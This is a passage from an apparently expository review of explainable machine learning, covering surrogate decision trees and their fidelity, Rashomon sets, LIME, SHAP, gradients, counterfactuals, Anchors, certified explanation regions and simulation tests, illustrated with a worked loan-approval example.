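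Recent surrogates can be very close to the original model on average. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 32 clinical models and wrote a surrogate for each. On test cases, its surrogates accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's surrogates. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, and the figure for the worst of them was 92.3%. The study tested surrogates in general, not trees in particular, and its measure doesn't show how often a surrogate would reach a different yes-or-no decision from the original.

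Some models have an exact surrogate tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes Vidal and Schiffer's method for turning a random forest, or another model built from many trees, into the smallest single tree that makes the same decision on every possible input. Nobody needs to check such a tree for errors, but it may have far more leaves than anyone can read. Even deciding whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard.

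### Errors concentrated in one leaf

Suppose the first lender replaces its tree with a neural network, keeps the tree to explain the network's decisions, and reports a fidelity of 95% on the 1,000 applicants. The tree is then wrong about the network's decisions for 50 of them.

The tree's overall fidelity is 95% however its 50 errors are distributed. If they are spread evenly, about six are among the 120 people in the first applicant's leaf, and her path correctly predicts the network's decision for about 95% of that group. But all 50 could be in her leaf, which would reduce the path's precision as a reason for the network's refusals to 58.3%. In a leaf of 100 people, 50 errors would reduce it to 50%.

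The way Trepan chooses leaves can leave this kind of failure in place. It ranks each leaf *n* by

reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf. A leaf with 40% of the cases and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. A leaf with 2% of the cases and a fidelity of only 50% scores 0.01, so Trepan splits the larger leaf first. This is a good way to raise the average. But if the tree reaches its size limit before the small leaf's turn comes, the people in that leaf get a reason that is wrong half the time.

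The obvious remedy is to report fidelity for each leaf. *ReasonX* gives each leaf of a surrogate tree an estimated probability that the black box makes the same prediction there. This probability is the precision of the leaf's path as a reason for the black box's decision. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth over differences between parts of the input space, and recommends flagging the regions where it is unreliable.

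Measuring agreement within a single leaf reliably takes enough test cases, however. If a surrogate agrees with the model on all 20 test cases in a leaf, the true rate of disagreement there could still be nearly 14%, at 95% confidence. A surrogate with 500 leaves would need 10,000 test cases, evenly distributed, to have even 20 in each leaf.

The errors may also fall on the cases that made the complex model worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) used linear formulas as surrogates for neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates with high fidelity lost the network's accuracy advantage over simpler models, and several predicted worse than a linear formula trained directly on the data. Someone who learned such a surrogate would know how the network usually behaves but might not know what it does better than a simple formula.

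### Training a network to fit small trees

In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) change the network instead of improving the surrogate. They start with expert-defined regions, such as groups of intensive-care patients at different levels of risk. During training, they penalize the network for decisions that would take a large tree to describe in any one region.

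To measure this, they fit a tree to the network's decisions in each region and count the average number of tests on a path. Adding up these averages works badly, because the network can reduce the total by making trivial decisions in an easy region while remaining complicated in a difficult one. They therefore tried penalising only the region with the longest paths, but two regions alternated as the worst, and training took about nine times as long. Their final version penalises the few worst regions together.

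They first tested the method on an artificial problem with 250 noisy training cases and a boundary that shifts up or down from one region to the next:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Average tests per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| On one tree for the whole network | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| On the sum over the regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| On the worst regions | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The single tree was the shortest, but making it that short meant the network no longer captured the shape of the boundary. The problem suited the regional method because the true boundary changed between regions. On four public datasets, the regional method again predicted better than the single-tree method when both had short paths, even though an automatic clustering program chose the regions.

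On those four datasets and two medical ones, the trees' fidelity to the networks was between 87.6% and 91.0%. Wu and colleagues want the network to depart from the trees on difficult cases, because otherwise it would be no better than the trees. Someone who learns the trees will therefore mispredict the network about one time in ten, and the averages don't show whether some regions are worse than others.

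Two clinicians examined the medical trees. An intensive-care specialist said they matched the categories he used for patients, and suggested new regions. An HIV specialist preferred a tree taken from the network to one trained directly on the same patients, because its tests captured more of the genetic information relevant to drug resistance. These are two people's opinions, and neither had to predict what the network would do.

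The method has a clear advantage for teaching because people know in advance which tree applies to which patient. An explanation of a single case usually doesn't show which other cases it applies to. But only someone who controls the training can use the method, so it can't help explain a black box that has already been trained. The penalty also pushes the network away from diagonal boundaries, even where they are correct, because a tree can't describe them briefly.

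### Equally good trees with different reasons

A small, accurate tree can be just one of many that would have done as well. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents the first program that finds every member of this set for small trees. The program scores each tree by its error plus a penalty for every leaf. For the COMPAS records, with one choice of penalty, 10¹² trees scored within 15% of the best.

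Retraining on slightly different data, a common way to check whether a tree is stable, finds very few of the other near-optimal trees. On one small benchmark, Xin and colleagues' program found about 100 million near-optimal trees. Several methods based on resampling or random search found at most about 20,000 distinct trees, most of which were not near-optimal.

Different good trees can give different impressions of which attributes matter. Some of the good trees for the COMPAS records relied heavily on the number of previous offences, while others hardly needed any particular measure of it. By contrast, in a survey about whether people would accept a bar coupon, the most important attribute in every good tree was how often they went to bars.

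Many of these trees make the same decisions and differ only in how they reach them. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) counted near-optimal trees with at most three tests per path. For the COMPAS records, they found 12,785 trees on average, but only 2,135 when they counted trees that make the same decisions on every possible input as one. For another coupon dataset, the count fell from 666 to 55.

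The lender's policy shows how such duplicates affect explanations. Here is another tree that makes the same decision as the original for every possible applicant:

- If income is 60 or more, approve.
- Otherwise, if the person has under two years in the job, refuse.
- Otherwise, approve if the debt ratio is 0.4 or less, and refuse if it is higher.

In the original tree, the two refused applicants take different paths, and the reason given to the second is her debts and her income. In this tree they take the same path, so she gets her other sufficient reason, her income and her short time in the job. Both reasons still predict refusals exactly, but the one she hears depends on which of two equivalent trees the lender built.

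The full set of sufficient reasons doesn't have this problem, provided it includes those based on attributes the tree didn't test. Sufficient reasons depend only on the decisions, so equivalent trees share them. McTavish and colleagues use this fact to rewrite a tree as a minimal list of conditions that is the same for every equivalent tree. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) shows that computing this list can take exponential time, and that some implementations might wrongly report two equivalent trees as different. It also proves that much faster methods can check equivalence. Two trees disagree only if a leaf of one overlaps a leaf with a different decision in the other, so comparing the leaves in pairs shows whether the trees are equivalent. For the lender's two trees, that takes at most 20 comparisons.

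Differences between trees' decisions matter more when the trees are surrogates for a network, because a surrogate's reasons may not be exact. Two surrogates that each agree with the network 95% of the time can disagree with each other on up to 10% of cases, and their fidelity scores give no grounds for preferring either one's reasons.

Even the same extraction program can produce different trees. Bastani and colleagues ran theirs ten times on the diabetes model and compared the trees node by node. With 2,000 generated cases per node, 52% of the corresponding nodes had the same test, and with 20,000, 67% did. The figures for an older method, which generates cases less efficiently, were 22% and 25%. These percentages may understate how well the trees agree, because trees with different tests can make identical decisions. The lender's two trees, for instance, have different tests at the root.

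More recent work measures stability on other kinds of surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) explains the same case repeatedly and scores how similar the resulting lists of weights are. *φ-Table* (2025), which fits formulas with one coefficient per attribute, reports both fidelity and stability because a surrogate can have one without the other. Fidelity was only moderate on both Californian house prices and concrete strength, but the coefficients were stable for concrete and less stable for house prices than for any other dataset. A stable surrogate can therefore keep getting the same cases wrong.

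Having many good trees also lets an explainer choose the one that is easiest to teach. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lists near-optimal trees from best to worst, up to 100 times as fast as earlier methods. Users can stop it when they have enough trees, then look for one that is smaller, fairer or free of an unwanted attribute. If the trees are surrogates, users could also look for the one whose worst leaf is most faithful.

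### Leaves that extend beyond the data

Every leaf covers a box of the input space, including parts where there were no cases. The lender's leaf for people with a debt ratio above 0.4 and an income of 60 or more has no upper limit on either number. If the tree makes the decisions, it will approve someone in this leaf with a debt ratio of 3. But if the tree imitates a network, and the highest debt ratio among the 1,000 applicants was 0.9, nobody has checked what the network does at 3. The tree still predicts approval there, as it does everywhere else in the leaf, and nothing marks that prediction as a guess.

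Generating extra cases moves this limit but doesn't remove it. Trepan draws the value of each attribute separately, so it may generate a person with sixty years in the same job and almost no income. Such cases test the network on unusual inputs, but some of the tree's few leaves may then describe people who don't exist. Bastani and colleagues' clusters keep more of the connections between attributes, so their program tests the model on more realistic cases and gathers less information about strange ones.

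They also prove that, as the number of generated cases grows, the extracted tree approaches the tree that the same procedure would build with unlimited data. Eventually, the two trees will agree on nearly all cases from the estimated distribution. The proof doesn't cover cases from other distributions or show that either tree agrees with the black box.

The paper's medical data show how easily the distribution can change. At one healthcare provider, 30% of patients had the diagnostic code for unspecified high blood fats and 2% had the code for the mixed type. At another, the figures were 18% and 19%. If a surrogate matched the model on every patient except those with the mixed-type code, its fidelity would be 98% at the first provider and 81% at the second.

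Attributes that usually vary together cause a related problem. Bastani and colleagues also studied a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. In simulations, the cart always started from about the same place, so its position was closely related to its speed, and the program could use either to choose its next move. One surrogate tree might test position and another speed, with almost equal fidelity, and their predictions would differ only when the cart started somewhere else.

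One precaution is to limit each rule to the range of the tested data, so that "a debt ratio above 0.4" becomes "a debt ratio between 0.4 and 0.9". The rule still covers the same 150 applicants but no longer applies to a ratio of 3. However, a new applicant can be within the tested range on every attribute and still have a combination of values that nobody has tried on the model.

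## Explanations of black-box decisions

A surrogate tree gives a prediction for every input, even where nobody has tested it. The best-known black-box methods explain one decision at a time, and most do not specify which other inputs the explanation holds for. To compare them, suppose the lender's tree is a black box to outsiders. Since we know the tree, we can check what each explanation implies about other applicants.

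### LIME's local formula

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a linear formula to a model's outputs around one case. On tables of data it usually works like this:

1. Describe the case by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "income under 60".
2. Generate variations on the case in which some of the facts no longer hold, and get the model's output for each.
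3. Weight each variation by how close it is to the case.
4. Find the linear formula *g* that minimises Σ *w*(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where *w*(*z*) is the weight of variation *z*, and report its coefficients.

The usual weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the case and σ is the kernel width. When σ is small, only the closest variations have much influence on the formula, and as σ grows, distant variations come to count almost as much as close ones.

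The choice of σ can change the explanation a great deal. Suppose LIME describes the first applicant by three facts: an income under 60, under two years in the job, and a debt ratio of 0.4 or less. Each fact can hold or not, which makes eight combinations. Let the output be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, let *D*² be the number of facts that differ from hers, and use each combination once. These are the best-fitting formulas:

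| Kernel width σ | Constant | Income under 60 | Under two years | Debt ratio of 0.4 or less | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 | 850 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 | −0.20 | 1,000 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.75 | 0.28 | −0.25 | 1,000 |

The last column gives the prediction for each applicant, which is refusal if the constant plus the coefficients of the facts that hold for that applicant add up to more than 0.5.

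The narrowest fit mostly reflects what happens when one fact changes. The first applicant would have been approved with a higher income or a longer time in the job, but not with a different debt ratio. But this fit's formula wrongly predicts approval for the 150 people who have high debts, low incomes and at least two years in the job, because they differ from her in two ways. The wider fits take these people into account, so they give less weight to time in the job and some weight to debts.

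This tree uses only three facts, and a linear formula happens to be able to imitate all of it, which is rarely possible with a complex model. Even here, an applicant who sees only the coefficients can't predict anyone's decision, because she needs the constant and the cut-off too. She also can't tell from the coefficients how wide a neighbourhood the formula was meant to fit.

### SHAP scores

SHAP starts from the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output, and divides that difference among the attributes. For any set of attributes *S*, let *v*(*S*) be the average output when those attributes keep the applicant's values and the others take values from people drawn at random. The score of attribute *j* is

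Φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · ( *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ),

where *d* is the number of attributes and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *j*. This amounts to adding the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each addition moves the output. Günther and colleagues point out that the most widely used SHAP software draws the other values without regard to those already fixed, so the scores can depend on how the model treats combinations that never occur.

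Calculating the lender's scores takes one more figure. Suppose that, of the 150 applicants with high debts and high incomes, 60 have under two years in the job. The scores for refusal are then:

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 45 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| One year in the job | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Debt ratio (0.3 or 0.5) | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Each column adds up to 1 − 0.37, the difference between a certain refusal and the average refusal rate. Staying longer in the job would not help the second applicant, despite her score of 0.14 for time in the job, because the tree refuses anyone with her debts and income however long they have been employed. The score is positive because a short time in the job would count against her if her debts were lower, and SHAP averages over such cases.

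The scores also depend on who else applies. In the town with steady jobs, 230 more people apply who have low debts, low incomes and more time in their jobs. This raises the first applicant's score for time in the job from 0.42 to 0.53, although neither she nor the tree has changed.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave SHAP out of their framework for auditing explanations because it is unclear which region of inputs its scores describe or which simple classifier they represent. When a lender refuses an applicant, the scores can show how the applicant's values compare with the population's, but not which other people the lender would refuse.

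### Gradients

A gradient describes the model's slope at a particular case. If a network puts someone's chance of refusal at 70%, the gradient might show that each extra thousand of income lowers it by two percentage points. That rate holds only for changes small enough that the slope stays the same, so an extra 15,000 might not lower the chance by 30 points. The curve could flatten out or drop suddenly before then. On the lender's tree, the gradient is zero for both applicants because the decision doesn't change until an attribute crosses a threshold.

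Several methods are designed to make gradients less local. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the case. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a chosen baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the case. The score of attribute *j* is the average gradient for *j* along that line, multiplied by the change in *j* from the baseline to the case. Like a SHAP score, it therefore reflects the model's behaviour at inputs far from the case.

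### Counterfactual advice for the two applicants

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would reverse the decision. The lender could tell the first applicant, "You will be approved once you have been in your job for two years." This is true of her but false of the second applicant, who differs only in her debt ratio. "You will be approved if you raise your income to 60" is true of both.

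The two pieces of advice have the same form, so the first applicant can't tell which one she can safely pass on to other refused applicants. The advice about income would work for all 370 people the tree refuses. The advice about staying longer would work for 120 of the 220 people who have under two years in the job and an income under 60, but it would fail for the other 100, who have high debts. Adding "provided your debt ratio is 0.4 or less" would correct the second piece of advice, but one changed application that succeeds isn't enough to identify that condition.

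Günther and colleagues separate two versions of the method. In the weak version, which practical software uses, a program searches near the original case until it finds some input with the opposite decision. This reveals the decision on one other input. In the strong version, the program finds the nearest such input, so every closer input must have the same decision as the original case.

For the lender, the strong version can be enough to predict the second applicant's refusal. If a year in the job, a thousand of income and a whole point of debt ratio each count as one unit of distance, the first applicant's nearest approval is one unit away, at two years in the job. The second applicant is 0.2 units from the first, so the tree must refuse her too. But this depends on the units. If a unit of income were a hundred thousand instead, the nearest approval would be 0.15 units away, at an income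 of 60 thousand, and the second applicant would be too far from the first for her refusal to be guaranteed.

The advice also depends on how many attributes the program may change at once. In the original units, a program that could change only one would advise the second applicant to raise her income by 15. If it could change several, it would advise her to lower her debt ratio to 0.4 and stay one more year in her job, because that is a much shorter distance. Both answers are correct, and either may be easier for an applicant to act on.

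### Anchors and its search for a rule

Anchors is the only method here whose explanations normally include which other inputs they cover. It builds a rule from facts about the case, adding one condition at a time. In each round, it samples inputs that satisfy each candidate rule, estimates the rule's precision from the model's outputs, and keeps the best candidates for the next round. Among the rules that are precise enough with high confidence, it returns the one with the widest coverage.

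Suppose the user requires a precision of 95% and Anchors measures precision and coverage on the lender's 1,000 applicants. For the first applicant, no single condition reaches 95%. The precision is 61.7% for "income under 60", 61.1% for "under two years in the job", and 20% for "debt ratio of 0.4 or less". The rule that combines the income and job conditions has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 22%, so Anchors returns it. This rule also covers the second applicant.

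For the second applicant, two rules with two conditions each reach 100% precision. The rule about income and time in the job covers 22% of applicants, and the rule about income and a high debt ratio covers 25%, so Anchors gives her the debt rule. Someone could prove from the tree that these rules have no exceptions. Anchors, however, only checks the inputs it tries, and a network's decision could be different for an untested applicant.

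The inputs that a rule covers may also be unrealistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg observe that, for images, Anchors measures coverage by superimposing part of the original picture on other pictures. The resulting rule may be precise on these composites but apply to almost no natural image other than the one it explains.

### Approximations and the domain where they hold

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare simple approximations of complex models to scientific models, which hold within a domain that the user must know. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to its load up to a limit, and an engineer can rely on this rule because she knows the limit.

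Someone who receives LIME's coefficients can use them to predict the model's other decisions, but she doesn't know which inputs they apply to. A rule from Anchors includes this information, since its conditions identify the people it covers. An ordinary counterfactual covers only a single input.

The best method also depends on the domain. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all approximate the model around a case. They include LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure approximation error.

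Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju then prove that no method can perform optimally across all neighbourhoods, which they call a no free lunch theorem. The narrowest of the three LIME fits, for example, describes single changes to the first applicant's facts most accurately, but it is wrong about 150 people further away. This problem would not arise if the model being explained were itself linear, because one formula would match it everywhere.

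They recommend choosing a method by how faithful it is to the black box. If the aim is to predict other decisions, the first step is to decide which other inputs matter. An applicant who wants to know whether a small pay rise would help needs a method that is accurate for figures close to her own. If she wants to predict decisions about her neighbours, the method must be accurate for people who may differ from her in several ways at once.

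### What SHAP scores cannot distinguish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone can work out from an attribute's score what the model would do if that attribute changed. Their theorem covers every scoring method with two properties:

- Completeness means that the scores add up to the output for the case minus the average output over the baseline.
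- Linearity means that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each attribute, each attribute's score is the one it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the attribute can vary continuously around the case, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. Its second assumption is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour the user is asking about inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

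Suppose a user has to choose between two accounts of the model, for instance that a higher income would raise the chance of approval or that it would lower it. Let *a* be the user's worst-case probability of being right when the first account is true, and *b* the same probability when the second is true. By the theorem, *a* + *b* ≤ 1 for any way of deciding from the scores alone. A coin toss reaches this limit, with *a* = *b* = 0.5.

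Suppose two lenders look only at income, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among applicants. One approves people with a probability of income/100, and the other with a probability of 1 − income/100. An applicant with an income of 50 has a 50% chance of approval with either lender, which is also the average chance. Completeness requires the scores for her features to add up to the difference between her chance and the average, so her income scores zero in both cases. The scores are the same even though a higher income would raise her chance with the first lender and lower it with the second.

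This applicant is in the middle, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity can arise for any applicant. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model has both. One can construct it by keeping a model unchanged near the applicant and changing it far away until the average produces the desired score.

The result means that some common inferences from these scores aren't valid in general. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the attribute will raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that changing it will have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that made the second kind of inference. It interpreted Shapley values (the quantities SHAP calculates) close to zero as showing that a criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

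Gradients do better at the narrow task of separating models that barely respond to an attribute from models that respond more than twice as strongly. They can separate them perfectly if the change is small enough. Complete and linear methods can't do this even for tiny changes, because their scores still depend on the distant baseline.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce the models it relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection in two ways. The first is a calculation with a simple family of models, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a normal distribution. At *x* = 1, and for suitable baselines, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

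They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks, explained 20 test cases, and checked whether the explanations could predict the effect of changing one attribute by up to 10% of its range. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering the attribute would increase the output more, and the other was to predict whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

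These tests seem a fair check on how people use the scores, but they don't show that the scores are wrong. SHAP correctly measures how an applicant's values move the output away from the average. Predicting the model's next decision about her requires knowing how the output would move from its current value, which is a different quantity.

Someone who can query a model can measure its sensitivity to an attribute directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random changes to the attribute are needed to detect that sensitivity. If the output can't change faster than *L* per unit, *n* queries with changes of up to δ detect an effect of at least ε with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a probability of at least 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of attributes that change together. For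 ten pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000 queries to exceed 90%.

### What the listener must already know about the model

Günther and colleagues apply their test of whether an explanation is informative, given what the listener already knows, to more than rules with exceptions. They prove results for each of the main methods:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
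|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the slope has a limit and cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP scores | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
| Some input with the opposite decision | any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
| The nearest input with the opposite decision | (always informative for these classes) | the model is any continuous function, or a tree of any depth |
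| A rule with no exceptions | (always informative for trees) | the model is a tree of any depth |

One can bend any differentiable function in a tiny area around the case being explained to give it any gradient there, without changing its output on a given finite sample of other inputs. So if the listener knows only that the model is differentiable, she learns nothing about its behaviour elsewhere from its gradient at one point. Limiting the size of the gradient does not prevent this unless there is also a limit on how quickly the gradient can change.

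SHAP draws on a much larger part of the input space, but its scores for one case may still not constrain a deep tree's other decisions. The scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one attribute value with the case. A tree of unlimited depth can put each sampled input in its own tiny leaf, with any decision, and use the rest of the space to produce the required scores. Günther and colleagues prove that the same problem affects models that only add up separate functions of each attribute, if each function is a tree of unlimited depth. This is surprising because SHAP recovers those functions' contributions to the case exactly.

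The two explanations in the table that stay informative both specify the model's decision throughout a region. This suggests adding a region to other explanations, which doesn't require simplifying the model. For gradients, the developer would give the slope at the case, a distance, and a limit on how quickly the slope changes within that distance. Günther and colleagues show that this explanation is informative whenever the model's slope has some limit, although the slope alone is not informative.

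They take their results to support the general conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every input must already be simple. They also find it hard to imagine that today's methods are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability.

These conclusions are slightly stronger than the proofs support. Günther and colleagues' definition treats every function in the class as possible, including ones whose outputs change abruptly between similar applicants. Someone with good reason to think such functions unlikely could learn something from a gradient, even if she couldn't rule them out. "Simple" is also a broad category. Günther and colleagues mention accurate image classifiers with low curvature, meaning that their slopes change slowly. They accept that their framework doesn't yet measure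 how much an explanation reveals, so it can't show whether an informative explanation is useful in practice.

### Whether an outsider can check the region

Stating a region helps only if the statement is true, and an auditor needs more pooled letters to check smaller regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this even for rules as simple as those from Anchors. They assume that at least some attributes vary continuously and that the auditor wants a reasonably accurate estimate of the share of explanations whose error rate is too high. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. For any auditing method, they construct a model and a set of explanations that make the estimate wrong at least a third of the time unless the sample is larger than roughly 1/λ, and the construction doesn't require an unusual population.

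They also describe a method that works if the regions are large enough. The auditor splits the cases into two groups and uses the decisions in one group to test the explanations in the other. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of cases needed is

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

where γ is the tolerable error rate of an explanation, ε₁ is the leeway allowed around γ, as a proportion of it, and ε₂ is the acceptable error in the final estimate. If all three are 0.1, regions that cover a tenth of the population need on the order of 100,000 cases. If the smallest region covers one person in a thousand, the figure is ten million.

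Passing this audit would not make an explanation trustworthy in every respect. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that a company could give explanations that match its model locally but mislead people in some other way. But failing the audit would be a good reason not to use the explanations for prediction.

### Certifying a region by querying the model

The auditor has difficulty because they have to wait for cases to fall inside a small region. Someone who can submit inputs to the model can instead choose ones inside that region. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) choose inputs this way in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* to add a region to an existing explanation, whichever method produced it.

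They look for the largest cube centred on the case in which the explanation stays accurate enough. They measure accuracy at each input by 1 − |*g*(*x*) − *e*(*x*)|, where *g*(*x*) is the model's output and *e*(*x*) is the output that the explanation predicts. Here they call this fidelity, although it applies to a single input rather than to a share of inputs. Their program, Ecertify, works like this:

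1. Choose a cube around the case.
2. Query the model at up to *Q* inputs in the cube, looking for one where fidelity is below a chosen minimum, θ.
3. If there is none, try a larger cube, leaving out the part already certified. If there is one, try a size between this cube and the last one that passed.
4. After a set number of rounds, return the largest cube that passed.

The simplest version of step 2 draws inputs uniformly from the cube. Another version picks a few centres and tests inputs clustered around each. The adaptive version starts the same way, then drops the half of the clusters with the highest fidelity and runs more queries on the rest, because those are more likely to contain a failure.

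No finite number of queries can prove that a cube has no exceptions, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Let *F* be the share of the tested region where fidelity is within ε of the worst value in the cube. With *Q* uniformly sampled queries, the probability that the program finds a value at least that bad is at least 1 − exp(−*QF*). For 1,000 queries, this lower bound is over 99.99% if *F* is 1%, but only 63% if *F* is 0.1%. The program can therefore miss a small region of exceptions, and because *F* isn't known in advance, Dhurandhar and colleagues have to estimate it from the queries.

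For the lender's first applicant, we take an explanation that simply predicts refusal, and measure the debt ratio in tenths, income in tens of thousands and time in the job in years. A perfect search would return a cube that extends almost one unit from the applicant in each direction, stopping just short of people with two years in the job. The cube includes debt ratios from just over 0.2 to just under 0.4, incomes from just over 35,000 to just under 55,000, and times in the job of up to almost two years, and the tree refuses everyone in it.

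The second applicant is not in the cube, even though the tree refuses her too. Her debt ratio is two units away from the first applicant's, and a cube must be equally wide in every direction. Anchors would have covered both applicants with one rule, since it can leave out the debt ratio. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that their approach could also certify boxes with unequal sides, though this would take more bookkeeping.

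The researchers first tested Ecertify on an artificial model whose largest valid cube was known to extend 1/*d* in each direction, where *d* is the number of attributes. With 10 attributes, the true value was 0.1, and the three versions of Ecertify gave values between 0.1 and 0.117 using 10,000 queries per cube. With 100 attributes, the three versions took between half a second and two seconds, while a general-purpose search tool adapted to the task took 56 seconds. With 10,000 attributes, the valid cube extended only 0.0001 in each direction, so a certified region can be correct and still too small to contain another real case.

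On real data, LIME's regions were typically much larger than SHAP's. SHAP usually matched the model exactly at the case but quickly became inaccurate away from it, while LIME was often less accurate at the case but held over a wider area. For one applicant in HELOC, a set of credit records with 23 attributes, LIME had a fidelity of 0.87 at the case and emphasised the average age of the person's accounts and the number of accounts in good standing, while SHAP emphasised an external risk estimate. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity was below the minimum of 0.75 even at the case itself, so LIME had no valid region, but SHAP did.

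Dhurandhar and colleagues then reused LIME explanations for other people in the HELOC records. Covering the dataset took about a tenth as many explanations, and less than 20% as many queries, as running LIME on everyone separately. To achieve this, they relaxed the test for belonging to a region, counting a person as covered if the attributes that LIME ranked in the top 60% were within the cube, even if the others were not. The formal guarantee doesn't extend to people with attributes outside the cube, but when the researchers checked, the reused explanations usually met the minimum fidelity.

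LIME's explanations were also more alike inside the certified regions. For 22 people with certified explanations, an average of 85% of the five most important attributes were the same in the explanations LIME gave to other people inside the region, compared with 77% for people outside. The correlation between the full attribute rankings was 0.74 inside and 0.61 outside. These differences are moderate, so the edge of a region doesn't sharply separate people to whom the explanation applies from people to whom it doesn't.

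The minimum of 0.75 may be too low for predicting decisions, because it allows the explanation to be off by 0.25. If the lender refuses anyone above 50% and the explanation predicts a 90% chance of refusal, the model's own figure must be at least 65%, so the prediction is still correct. But if the explanation predicts 60%, the model's figure could be 35%, and the lender would approve the loan. An applicant using a certified explanation to predict the decision on a neighbour's loan therefore has to check that the neighbour's figures are inside the region and that the predicted chance is more than 25 percentage points from the cut-off.

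## Whether explanations help people predict a model

The predictions so far about the lender's applicants assume a listener who understands an explanation exactly, remembers it and applies it without mistakes. Real people forget reasons, misread them, or apply them to cases they don't fit. To find out how much an explanation helps in practice, researchers run simulation tests, which compare how well people predict a model's decisions with and without explanations.

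### Two forms of the test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use two forms of the test, both based on proposals by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In the forward test, people see a new input and predict the model's decision. In the counterfactual test, they see an input and the model's decision on it, and they predict the decision on an altered version of the input.

A forward test of the lender's tree might show people several applicants with decisions and reasons, hide these, and then ask people to predict the decision for the second applicant. A counterfactual test might keep the first applicant's refusal in view and ask what the decision would be if her debt ratio rose from 0.3 to 0.5. That change would make her application the same as the second applicant's, so both questions have the same answer. But in the counterfactual test, people start from a known decision and only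 need to judge whether the change would reverse it.

Weld and Bansal (2018), in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a model is interpretable to the degree that a person can predict how changing an attribute would affect its output. They prefer this to asking whether people can predict the output itself, which is harder. Their example is a model that judges the mood of a text by adding up weights for thousands of words. Nobody can do that sum in their head, but a single weight shows how the total would change if the word were missing. Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test requires a person to predict the new decision, so they also have to know how far the original total was from the cut-off.

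### What a fair test has to control

The test cases must differ from the explained cases. People who read an applicant's refusal letter and then predict the decision on her application only have to copy the answer. LIME's explanations also reveal the answer when they include the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same cases for explanation and prediction.

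A fair test also needs a baseline, because people can predict well without explanations. Someone who predicts approval for every applicant will be right on 63% of the lender's decisions, and someone who has seen a few decisions may do better. The test should therefore compare people who saw examples with reasons to people who saw the same examples without them.

People can also predict a model's output by knowing the right answer, even if they don't understand the model. Hase and Bansal's network used the Adult census records to predict who earned over $50,000, and it was 83.5% accurate. A person who always knew the true answer would therefore predict the network's output correctly 83.5% of the time without learning anything about the network. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of cases that the network got right and wrong in each class, so that the true answer would match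 the network's output only half the time.

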